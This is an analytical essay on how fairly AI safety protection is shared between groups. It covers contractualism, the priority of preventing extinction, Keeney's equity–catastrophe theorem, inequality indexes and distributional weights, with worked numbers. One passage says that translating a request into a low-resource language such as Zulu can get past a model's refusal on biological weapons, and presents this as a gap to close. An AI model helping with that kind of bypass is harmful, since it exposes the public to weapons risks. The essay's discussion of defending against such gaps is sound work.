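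Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims deserve full compensation. If a lost arm called for $1 million, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it would call for only $1, and Jeb would be owed no more than neighbours who were never hit. Endörfer calls this result callous and prefers the ex post view, under which society may permit a risky activity if it compensates the people who are actually hurt. A developer whose programme diverted attackers to clinics could pay for the clinics' defences and recovery. But no payment can make up for a death, so for the gravest harms, preventing the extra risk matters more than compensation.

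### Does preventing extinction come first?

Some philosophers think extinction is so much worse than other harms that preventing it should come before questions of distribution. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he took 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure for the number of future lives at stake. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. By this reasoning, no gap between A and B could matter as much as even that small reduction in risk.

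*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes two other philosophers who reason similarly. Toby Ord considers it parochial to favour people alive now over the far larger number yet to be born. William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and consider what they would then want the present generation to do.

Jecker and colleagues reply that the focus on extinction draws attention away from the fair sharing of AI's present risks and benefits. They list current harms, such as medical advice that varies with a patient's race and AI systems trained on data that leave out poor countries. They also point to a conflict of interest, since many of the loudest warnings come from leaders of companies that profit from AI. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie likewise warn that the prospect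 of extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers.

The wealth and background of the people who worry about extinction are good reasons to check their forecasts, but do not show that the forecasts are wrong. Jecker and colleagues object more directly that people who never exist because of extinction are not wronged by it. Contractualists can agree, since they think we owe justification to actual people. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) argues that contractualists should generally put the complaints of people who certainly exist before those of people who may not.

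But an outcome can be bad without wronging anyone. Dismissing the loss of future generations because nobody would be there to suffer from it relies on Temkin's Slogan, which holds that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. The levelling-down objection relies on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects the Slogan to defend equality needs another reason for ignoring the loss of future people.

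The case for preventing extinction also does not depend entirely on future people. If the chance of extinction from AI were 1 in 1,000 a year, it would add 100 deaths per 100,000 people to the expected toll in both A and B, as much as all the harms in the example combined before any safety measures. Halving that chance would lower B's rate by 50 deaths per 100,000, more than B's entire gain in case (i). A person who cared only about B would then have good reason to put preventing extinction first. At 1 in 10 million a year, extinction would add only 0.01 deaths per 100,000 people, and the case for preventing it would have to rest on future generations. Jecker and colleagues stress that nobody can estimate this probability from past statistics, the way one can for asteroid strikes.

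### Can one budget serve both aims?

The two aims compete in some places. An engineer who spends a year looking for deception in AI models cannot spend the same year writing Swahili safety data on self-harm. According to Jecker and colleagues, MacAskill concedes that his view supports moving resources away from present problems such as global poverty. But their paper does not measure how much attention or money concern about extinction has taken from other work. Silva found that very few published safety papers dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, which suggests that the direct competition in published research is small. The many other safety papers compete for the same researchers and money.

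Some measures both lower total risk and make protection more equal. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but not in Zulu, an attacker can get around the safeguard with a translation program. Fixing the Zulu version protects Zulu speakers from harmful answers and protects everyone from the attacker. Disease surveillance and vaccine production in poor countries would help against both ordinary and engineered epidemics. Jecker and colleagues suggest that solidarity between people alive today may make countries better able to cooperate against threats to all of humanity. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they call for partnership with people whom AI has left behind. Such partnership could also reveal failures that a developer had missed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (2024), Law, Syropoulos and Earp want bioethics to cover several generations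 at once.

Where the aims compete, a sufficientarian could set aside enough money to give everyone basic protection and spend the rest on preventing extinction. Someone who cared only about Bostrom's figure could not accept this in principle, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh the basic protection. She might accept it in practice if further spending on preventing extinction achieved little, or if visible unfairness made people less willing to support safety measures. More money would not remove every conflict, since the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for sharing risk equally can conflict with a preference for avoiding catastrophes.

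## Does sharing risk equally conflict with preventing catastrophes?

Keeney's proof concerns a planner who cannot lower the expected number of deaths and can only decide how to spread the risk. Two people, Rosa and Sam, are enough to show the difficulty. The planner has three options:

- Shared fate: a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does.
- Lottery: a coin toss decides which of them dies.
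- Named victim: Rosa dies and Sam lives.

Each option has one expected death, so anyone who looks only at expected deaths will be indifferent. Other standards rank the options differently.

| Standard | Shared fate | Lottery | Named victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances beforehand (ex ante equity) | Joint best | Joint best | Worst |
| Equal outcomes afterwards (ex post equity) | Best | Joint worst | Joint worst |
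| Avoiding large death tolls (catastrophe aversion) | Worst | Joint best | Joint best |

Someone who wants equal chances and no risk of a double death can choose the lottery. But someone who also wants Rosa and Sam to end up equal can't be sure of getting all three, because shared fate is the only option that guarantees equal outcomes and also the only one that could kill them both.

Intuitions about whether people should face a risk together differ from case to case. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) notes that the US President and Vice-President don't fly together, so that one crash cannot kill both. It also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. Schelling thought the family should all board the same plane. Each member's chance of dying is the same however they divide, but if they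 fly together, a crash will leave hardly anyone to grieve.

The problem behind the three options comes from the economist Peter Diamond, whose paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) challenged an argument for utilitarianism by John Harsanyi. If only one of two people can have a prize, Diamond thought it better to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them. But however the coin lands, one person gets the prize and the other does not. The lottery between Rosa and Sam also always ends in one death, as naming a victim does. So a planner who judges options only by their outcomes, and gives both lives equal weight, cannot prefer the lottery.

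*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) starts from a more general result that Harsanyi had proved. If a planner maximises the expected value of outcomes for society and also respects everyone's own expected utility, she has to rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, so she cannot take equality into account. An egalitarian must therefore give up one of the two principles. Those who favour ex ante equity give up maximising expected social value, and those who favour ex post equity give up respecting everyone's own expected utility.

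### Keeney's theorem

Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that ex ante equity also conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Let Rosa's risk of death be p₁ and Sam's p₂, and let the risks be independent, so that one death doesn't change the chance of the other. The expected number of deaths, s = p₁ + p₂, is fixed. The planner assigns utilities u(0), u(1) and u(2) to zero, one and two deaths, regardless of who dies.

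Both die with probability p₁p₂, exactly one dies with probability s − 2p₁p₂, and neither dies with probability 1 − s + p₁p₂. Multiplying each probability by its utility and collecting terms gives

Expected utility = u(0) + s[u(1) − u(0)] + p₁p₂[u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

Only the last term depends on how the planner divides the risk. Since p₁p₂ = [s² − (p₁ − p₂)²]/4, the product grows as the gap between the two risks narrows. Equalising the risks therefore raises expected utility only if the last bracket is positive, which means that

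½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

A planner with such utilities would prefer an equal chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. A catastrophe-averse planner has the opposite preference, so for her the bracket is negative and equalising the risks makes things worse.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example with one expected death.

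| Risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/16 | 10/16 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |

Suppose the planner's utility is u(0) = 0 for no deaths and u(1) = −1 for one death. If she is catastrophe-averse and sets u(2) at −3, equalising the risks lowers expected utility from −19/16 to −20/16. If she sets u(2) at −1.5, equalising raises it from −14.5/16 to −14/16. If she sets u(2) at −2, so that the second death counts exactly as much as the first, she is indifferent.

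Bernard and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of people. Shifting risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one always makes the distribution of the death toll more spread out, if all the risks are independent before and after the shift.

But the effect can be tiny. In case (i) of the two-group example, a million people suffer an average of 240 serious harms a year, at rates of 20 per 100,000 in group A and 60 in group B. If the harms are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number typically differs from its average, is about 15.49. Giving everyone a rate of 24 per 100,000 would raise it by less than 0.001. Only a planner extremely averse to catastrophe would leave B at three times A's risk to avoid that increase.

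### What people choose in surveys

Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed found that people would accept a risk of larger death tolls. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 53 people decided how to divide scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Giving everyone a low dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. Both plans had ten expected deaths. All but one person chose to share the serum equally, although this made very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely.

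When Keller and Sarin asked which plan was fairer, people nearly always named the one they had chosen. They may therefore have chosen it because they cared about fairness, not because they liked gambling with lives.

An earlier study found the reverse. In a 1982 note that shares Keeney's title, *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each member. Of the 118, 100 preferred the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to spread the risk.

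All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved risks to fewer than 1,000 people, so they are weak evidence of how people would weigh a threat to a whole country or to humanity.

### Ways out of the conflict

Keeney's planner cares only about the number of deaths. Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, argued that standard utility functions are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that the conclusion about liking risk is therefore invalid. For example, the lottery and the named victim both result in one death, so both get the value u(1), and no utility based on the death count can favour the lottery.

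Anyone who accepts this objection can't judge a policy by its death toll alone, and has to decide how bad unfairness is. According to Fleurbaey, Broome later defended the view that fairness can be part of a person's utility. Dying after losing a fair lottery would then be a different outcome from dying without having had a chance of surviving, and the planner could prefer the lottery while still maximising expected utility. But a planner who can redescribe outcomes freely could justify almost any choice.

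*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), a later paper by Keeney and Winkler, separates fairness of chances from fairness of outcomes and puts both into one model along with loss of life. In the example with u(2) at −3, equalising the risks lowers the planner's expected utility by 1/16. Suppose she also subtracts k times the gap between Rosa's risk and Sam's, to account for fairness of chances. Closing the gap of 1/2 then adds k/2, so she should equalise if k is above 1/8. She can now be averse to catastrophe and still choose equal risks, but she has to choose k herself because the theorem doesn't determine it.

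Fishburn, in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), examined six principles of equity for two people and worked out which were compatible. A planner using this approach has to choose among principles that may each look attractive alone. Fishburn and Straffin, in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989), compared whole distributions of possible victims instead of scoring deaths and fairness separately.

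The full distribution can matter even when everyone's risk and the chances of each death toll are known. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes rosters for five factory workers. Under two of the rosters, each worker has the same risk of death, and the chances of one death or three are the same. But one worker could die only alone under the first and only with two colleagues under the second. People who think it is worse to die alone will care about this difference.

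Tracking every possible group of victims soon becomes impractical, since even 20 people can form more than a million groups. Gajdos and colleagues therefore record only each person's chance of dying in a group of each size, which takes 400 numbers for 20 people. This leaves out who the other victims are, so the loss of a whole village would look the same as an equal number of deaths scattered across a country.

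Fleurbaey rejects the usual forms of both ex ante and ex post equity. His objection to ex ante equity uses the example of a change in climate that will certainly make the distribution of well-being much worse, though nobody knows which regions will lose. If everyone is as likely to gain as to lose, nobody's expected utility falls, so a planner who looks only at prospects must judge the change harmless. He objects to the usual ex post rules because they can override people's own attitudes to risk even when everyone is certain to share the same fate.

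His solution is to find, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of those levels. For example, let life be worth 1 and death 0, and measure each outcome by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. If one of two people dies, the outcome is worth (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25. The lottery and the named victim are both worth 0.25, while shared fate is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

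This rule gives up catastrophe aversion. Fleurbaey suspects that large death tolls seem especially bad only because they might endanger later generations, whom a planner should already have counted. The rule also makes it hard to assess one group's protection separately, because the answer can depend on how well off unaffected people are, including people who have already died. It favours the lottery over the named victim only if fair chances are already part of people's well-being.

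The conflict is milder when the only outcomes are life and death. In *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012), Bovens and Fleurbaey found more ways to respect both ex ante and ex post aims in such cases than when well-being can take many values.

### When AI harms strike together

Keeney assumes that people's risks are independent, which is a poor assumption for many serious AI harms. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, one flaw can affect them all on the same day, and a contagious engineered virus would endanger whole populations at once. For two people, the expected utility formula still works if we replace p₁p₂ with the actual probability that both die, but equalising their risks no longer necessarily raises that probability.

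Bernard and colleagues start with two people who face independent 1/2 and 1/4 risks of death, then change both risks to 3/8, which leaves the expected number of deaths at 0.75. The result depends on how the two deaths are related after this change.

| Risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4, independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| 3/8 each, slightly less likely to die together than if independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
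| 3/8 each, never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| 3/8 each, always die together | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Sharing the risk equally can therefore leave the danger of both people dying unchanged, remove it or triple it. For two people, Bernard and colleagues prove that the conflict remains if equalising the risks does not lower the correlation between them. If it lowers the correlation enough, equalising also reduces the danger of catastrophe. In a large population, whether the two goals conflict also depends on how the change affects everyone else's risks, and the correlations between pairs of people are not enough to settle it.

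Sometimes the two goals don't conflict, because everyone in a group would live or die together anyway. Gajdos and colleagues imagine a hurricane that will destroy one of two cities of equal size. The government can protect one city completely or halve the risk to both. The chance that a city's whole population dies is the same under either plan, so halving the risk to both makes the risks equal without making a catastrophe more likely. A government defending two regional power grids against an AI-run attack might face a similar choice.

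Equal protection can also create a shared weakness. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that makes good and bad drivers about equally safe, but whose software could fail in every car at once. AI defences could create the same weakness among clinics. Suppose ten clinics each rely on a tool with a 10% chance of failing, and a clinic closes if its tool fails but not otherwise. If they all share one tool, the chance that all ten close together is 10%. If they use different tools that fail independently, that chance is one in ten billion. In both cases the clinics face equal risks and the expected number of closures is one, so they can be equally well protected without all using the same tool.

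Keeney's conflict also arises only when the expected harm is fixed. A developer that repairs its safeguards in Yoruba without weakening them in English lowers the expected harm, and need not make a catastrophe more likely unless the repair adds a new way for all the safeguards to fail at once. The conflict is more relevant when a developer has a fixed budget and must reduce one group's protection to increase another's.

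Extinction is the extreme case of correlated risk, since everyone would die together. Suppose a world of 8 billion people had to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and the certain loss of 8 million people. Both options have the same expected number of deaths among people alive today. A catastrophe-averse planner would accept the certain loss. The gamble scores higher under Fleurbaey's rule with square roots, at 0.999 compared with 0.999², or about 0.998, for the certain loss. Counting the future lives that extinction would prevent would reverse that ranking if there were enough of them.

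Regulators can limit unequal risks and large accidents separately. Rheinberger and Treich describe caps on the risk to any one person. They also describe limits, used in several European countries, on how often accidents of a given size may happen. A catastrophe-averse version of these limits might require accidents that kill at least 100 people to be 100 times rarer than those that kill at least 10, instead of ten times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory. A regulator who used both kinds of limit for AI would also need to know how often failures happen together, which can't be determined from an average failure rate or from a separate rate for each group.

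## How can unequal protection be measured?

The simplest way to measure unequal protection is disaggregated reporting, which means publishing a safety result for each group as well as for the whole population. In case (i) of the two-group example, a developer would publish rates of 20 for group A and 60 for group B next to the overall rate of 24. The developer can publish these figures without deciding how much inequality matters, and readers who also know the size of each group can calculate other measures from them. But it is hard to tell from a table of 60 languages whether protection has become more equal since last year, so analysts also use summary numbers.

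### Rates, gaps and ratios

The table applies three simple summaries to the example. Its last row is the alternative programme that lowered both groups' rates to 31.

| | A's rate | B's rate | Overall rate | Worst-off group's rate | Gap (B − A) | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| (i) B gains less | 20 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| (ii) B gains nothing | 20 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
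| (iii) B becomes less safe | 20 | 120 | 30 | 120 | 100 | 6 |
| Equal programme | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 1 |

All three summaries distinguish the cases much more clearly than the overall rate does, but each leaves something out. The worst-off group's rate is the same in case (ii) as before the measures, even though the measures made 90% of people far safer. The gap and the ratio are both at their best before the measures, so a regulator who targeted either one alone would reward levelling down.

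The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a safeguard fails on 20% of harmful requests in one language and 10% in another, and an update lowers these rates to 12% and 4%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the ratio grows from 2 to 3. This happens because the failure rate fell by more points in the first language (8 against 6) but by a larger proportion in the second (60% against 40%). A developer could truthfully report that the disparity had shrunk in points, and a critic could truthfully respond that it had grown in relative terms.

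The gap is easier to convert into a number of people harmed. If B has 100,000 members, a gap of 40 per 100,000 means that A's level of protection would spare them 40 serious harms a year. The ratio is better at revealing a faulty safeguard when both rates are low, but it becomes erratic when a rate is close to zero. Neuwinger and colleagues' lowest and highest rates for Qwen3.5-27B are 0.0% and 1.2%. The gap is only 1.2 points, but the ratio is undefined because the lower rate is zero.

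### Why indexes built for income mislead

With more than two groups, the gap between the best- and worst-protected groups leaves out those in the middle. An inequality index covers the whole distribution. Economists have developed many such indexes for income, but risk differs from income in relevant ways. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* (2013) points out that a person's risk of death or disease lies between 0 and 1, while income has no such limits, and that a government can transfer income between people but cannot transfer risk in the same way.

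The most serious problem with applying income inequality indexes to risk is that more income is good and more risk is bad. In *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, Sheriff and Maguire (2020) explain how this affects the Atkinson index, which several pollution studies have used. The index gives extra weight to people with low values, who are the poor when it measures income but the people who are already safest when it measures risk.

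The Atkinson index, like Fleurbaey's rule, uses an "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Applying the same square-root formula to the rates in case (iii) gives (0.9√20 + 0.1√120)² ≈ 26.2. This is below the overall rate of 30, so the formula treats the inequality as making the population safer. Sheriff and Maguire's correction reverses the sign of one parameter, so an analyst averages the rates raised to the power 1.5 and raises the result to the power 2/3. This gives 35.5, which is above 30, so the inequality now counts as making the population less safe.

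Even the corrected index depends only on the proportions between people's risks. Cox (2012), in *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks*, rejected the whole approach as "neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable". Sheriff and Maguire discuss one of his objections using two pairs of people. In one pair, the risks of death are 0.001 and 0.0002. In the other, they are 1 and 0.2, so one person is certain to die. An index of proportions gives both pairs the same score, because in each pair one person's risk is five times the other's.

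The result can also depend on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. In the example with two languages, the safeguard's success rates rose from 80% and 90% to 88% and 96%. The ratio of the higher success rate to the lower fell from 1.13 to 1.09, while the ratio of the higher failure rate to the lower rose from 2 to 3. Sheriff and Maguire prove that Atkinson's method can produce contradictory rankings of this kind. They accept several of Cox's criticisms but think a different formula avoids the problem.

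### One score for danger and inequality

The formula they recommend is the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. For harms, it is

E = (1/b) × ln[mean of exp(bx)],

where x is each person's risk, exp(bx) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power bx, ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp, and b is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. The score E is the equal risk that would be just as bad as the actual distribution.

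With b = 0.02, bx for a member of A in case (i) is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and exp(0.4) is about 1.49. For a member of B, bx is 1.2, and exp(1.2) is about 3.32. The mean is 0.9 × 1.49 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.67. Its logarithm is about 0.516, and dividing that by 0.02 gives 25.8. The same steps give 36.7 for case (ii) and 44.7 for case (iii).

These scores are much further apart than the overall rates. The score adds 1.8 harms per 100,000 to the overall rate for inequality in case (i) and 14.7 in case (iii). The equal programme scores 31, the same as its overall rate, because it has no inequality. A planner who used the score would therefore choose the equal programme over cases (ii) and (iii), but would still prefer case (i).

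Sheriff and Maguire derive the formula by imagining someone who dislikes uncertainty and will receive the risk of a randomly chosen member of the population. Their two main additional assumptions are that an analyst can rank outcomes for B without knowing A's, and that adding the same risk to everyone raises the score by exactly that amount. The score then ranks policies the same way whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. It also gets worse whenever anyone's risk rises, so levelling down never improves it. If A's rate in case (i) rose to 60, the score would go from 25.8 to 60.

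Choosing b is a moral judgment. A larger b gives more weight to an extra point of risk for someone who is already in danger, much as the priority view does. When b is 0.02, that weight doubles for every 35 points of risk the person already faces.

| b | Weight on a point of B's risk in case (i), if A's counts as 1 | Score (i) | Score (ii) | Score (iii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
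| 0.005 | 1.2 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 25.8 | 36.7 | 44.7 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 38.5 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Extremely large | No limit | 60 | 100 | 120 |

The score is the overall rate when b is close to 0, which suits someone who wants to minimise the total, and the worst-off group's rate when b is extremely large, which suits a follower of maximin. The equal programme scores better than case (iii) for any b above about 0.002. Above about 0.115, case (iii) scores worse than having no safety measures.

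A small change in b can also reverse a developer's priorities. In case (iii), with b at 0.02, a one-point cut in risk counts 7.4 times as much for a member of B as for a member of A. If a one-point cut takes the same resources in either group, A still comes first, because B needs a weight above nine to take priority. Raising b to 0.025 increases the weight to 12.2, which puts B first.

Sheriff and Maguire look for reasonable values of b in research on income. They start from an elasticity, here the percentage by which the weight on further harm grows when a person's risk rises by 1%. The US Census Bureau often reports income inequality using elasticities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If everyone's rate is 100, as at the start of the example, an elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to b = 0.5/100 = 0.005. The only study they found on an environmental question, a hypothetical clean-up, had a mean elasticity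 of 0.72 and a median of 2.8, which would put b at 0.0072 or 0.028. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* (2011) called for research on the right range. Nine years later, Sheriff and Maguire still described it as an open question and advised analysts to try several values.

Analysts also have to adjust b when they change units. If they express the rates per million instead of per 100,000, every rate becomes ten times as large, and b must fall from 0.02 to 0.002. If they left b at 0.02, they would get a score for case (i) equivalent to 48.5 per 100,000 instead of 25.8.

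Sheriff and Maguire applied the score to a proposed US limit on formaldehyde, a chemical that escapes from pressed wood and can cause cancer. Congress had acted partly because of high levels in the trailers that housed people after Hurricane Katrina. But new homes with new furniture have the most formaldehyde, so the limit might have helped mainly richer people. The table gives the scores in fatal cancers per million people.

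| | No new rule | Proposed rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People above the poverty line | 1.328 | 1.272 | 1.124 |
| People below the poverty line | 1.500 | 1.427 | 1.246 |
| Gap | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Both groups became safer under either rule, and poor people gained more. The scores also account for differences within each group, because Sheriff and Maguire had estimates for many kinds of home and household. Someone measuring protection against cyberattacks would want the same detail, since a group such as "hospitals" includes large hospitals with security teams and small ones without.

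The score covers only the harm the analyst puts into it. As Sheriff and Maguire acknowledge, it compares the risks of rich and poor people as if their incomes were the same. If two groups have equal rates of fraud but only one can recover its money, their scores will be equal unless x measures lasting loss instead of the number of frauds. Cox also wanted comparisons to reflect the many risks each person faces and how they change over time. A group slightly worse protected against each of ten harms might look almost equal in ten separate scores.

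### Weighting money by income

Governments more often compare policies with cost-benefit analysis, which converts their effects into money and adds them up. Adler (2016) explains in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* that the usual sum does not account for whether the people who gain are richer or poorer than those who lose. Distributional weights change this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a number that is higher for people with lower incomes.

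The British government's official guidance gives a formula for them. Under the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the weight for a group is

w = (median income of the population / median income of the group)^1.3,

after an adjustment for the size and make-up of households. A pound counts as 2^1.3 ≈ £2.46 for a group on half the median income and as 0.5^1.3 ≈ £0.41 for a group on twice the median.

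Suppose the government can afford one of two measures against AI-written scams. The first would save £10 million for households on twice the median income, and the second would save £5 million for households on half the median. The first would save more money, but weighting the savings by income reduces its value to £4.1 million and raises the second's to £12.3 million. Officials who use weights must show both the weighted and unweighted figures, so ministers can see how much the result depends on the weights.

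The *Green Book* also asks officials to consider whether a gain in one place causes losses nearby, which would matter if a defence only drove attackers elsewhere. But it defines social value as value to UK residents, so a safeguard that protected people in Nigeria would not add to the total, however poor they were.

The United States adopted distributional weights and then dropped them. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, did not mention them. A revision in November 2023 allowed agencies to use them and recommended an exponent of 1.4, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. With that exponent, a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for one person as for someone with twice the income. Agencies still had to publish unweighted figures, and they could decide when to analyse distribution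 and which groups to compare.

The revision applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024. Less than a year later, an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) told the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. The order's stated purpose was to reduce the cost of regulation, and it gave no specific reason for dropping the weights. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the modelling and data problems that the 2023 guidance raised. The think tank Equitable Growth (2025) answers that many federal agencies could use weights without much time or expense.

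A harder objection is that nobody can observe the correct weights. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, reviews the main ways of estimating how much more an extra dollar does for a poor person than for a rich one:

- Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, but they then have to assume that a step from 5 to 6 means the same for everyone.
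- They can see how much people will pay for a small gain in safety, if they assume that the gain is worth the same to each person.
- They can study how people choose between gambles, but Hammitt thinks this shows only which gamble someone prefers, and not how much better off it would make her. Adler and Broome disagree and treat such choices as a measure of well-being.
- They can work backwards from tax rates, if they assume that governments set taxes to maximise social welfare.

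Hammitt concludes that people must choose the weights by judgement. Two planners who agreed on how much a dollar benefits each person could still choose different weights. A utilitarian would weight by that benefit alone, while a prioritarian would multiply it by a second factor that is larger for people who are worse off. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, likewise distinguish correcting for differences in what money is worth to people from a concern for equity itself. Hammitt adds that, at the same income, weights should probably be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left. An agency that followed this advice would give less weight to a pensioner's scam loss than to the same loss by a younger person with the same income.

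Weights based on income also don't account for gaps that have other causes. A Yoruba speaker and an English speaker with the same income would get the same weight, even if a chatbot's safeguards worked for only one of them.

### Counting health by group

Health economists use distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures effects in health instead of money. They estimate how much health each social group gains from a treatment, then subtract the health that group loses because the money is no longer available for other care. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year in full health or a longer period in poorer health.

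It would also be useful in AI safety to subtract the harms that an alternative project would have prevented. Suppose a developer's new safeguard prevents 90 harms in group A and 10 in group B, but another project with the same budget could have prevented 60 in A and 20 in B. Compared with that project, the safeguard prevents 30 more harms in A and 10 fewer in B. A report that listed only the harms the safeguard prevented would show a gain for B, but not that B would have gained more from the other project.

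NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, proposed in a consultation document to compare health gains across five groups, from the most to the least deprived areas, without giving extra weight to gains in the poorer ones. Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025) quotes a letter in which Sreeram Ramagopalan reports that NICE did not consider the evidence for such weights robust enough. An analyst can therefore describe who gains without deciding how much weight to give equality.

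NICE has proposed that analysts assume all groups take up a treatment equally unless strong evidence shows otherwise. The same assumption would be risky for AI. Analysts who assumed that clinics install security updates as promptly as banks do would leave out one of the main reasons clinics may be less safe.

### What AI developers and regulators would need to record

Even the simplest measures need a separate result for each group. Developers can produce some of these results by testing their models, but others depend on what happens to people and organisations afterwards.

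| Data | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by language | Harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and whether the model understood | A model that is safe only because it cannot follow the language |
| Results by country and income | Safeguard failures, access to defensive tools, and which version of a model people use | Poorer users who depend on weaker models |
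| Time to repair | When someone found, reported and repaired each flaw, and when users installed the repair | Clinics that stay exposed for longer than banks |
| Incident records | The kind of harm, who suffered it, what they lost and how much they recovered | Groups that suffer more lasting damage from the same attack |

Averaging only completed repairs can make repair times look too short, because the slowest cases are unfinished and so aren't counted. On Anthropic's dashboard, such an average would exclude the 88% of reports that maintainers had not yet repaired by November 2026. A better measure is the share of flaws that users have closed within a set period after a report, such as 30 days. To calculate it, researchers would need to know when each kind of user installed the repair.

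Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, propose indicators for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. They are concerned with three differences between users: whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. They suggest three possible indicators:

- how widely people use agents at each level of income and in each place
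- how far free agents fall behind paid ones on the same set of tasks
- how agents of different quality perform against one another in controlled contests, such as negotiations

The indicators measure advantage in general, but researchers could adapt them to safety. They could give free and paid agents the same set of fraudulent messages and count how many each detects, or test a scammer's agent against defending agents of different quality. The second test would be especially informative because a cheap agent that improves every year may still protect its user less if attackers' agents improve faster.

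Sharp and colleagues also give reasons to interpret such figures carefully. Some people choose not to use agents, so a low rate of use does not always mean that something is stopping them. An agent's reasoning, speed, reliability and access to other software can improve at different rates, so a test of one may miss a growing gap in another. People with few alternatives may depend more on their agents and so be hurt more by the same failure. Sharp and colleagues propose these indicators as a research agenda and report no measurements of their own.

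### How the figures can mislead

The choice of groups can hide a gap. Suppose that half the members of B in case (i) face a rate of 20 and the other half a rate of 100. B's average is still 60 and the overall rate is still 24. But treating the two halves as separate groups would raise the measured worst-off rate from 60 to 100, and the Kolm–Pollak score from 25.8 to 29.0. A developer free to choose its own groups could pick the division that makes its results look best.

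Dividing people into smaller groups makes each group's measured rate of harm less reliable. Sixty languages, ten income levels and three age bands make 1,800 groups, many with very few people. In a community of 10,000 people, rates of 60 and 100 per 100,000 mean 6 and 10 serious harms a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Small samples also exaggerate the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a model fails on exactly 5% of harmful requests in each of 60 languages, and a tester sends 200 requests in each. By chance, the worst language will typically show a failure rate of about 9% and the best about 2%. Publishing only those two figures would suggest a large inequality that doesn't exist. Even if a model passes all 200 tests in a language, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. Testers should therefore publish a margin of error for each group and retest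 the groups that look worst with new requests.

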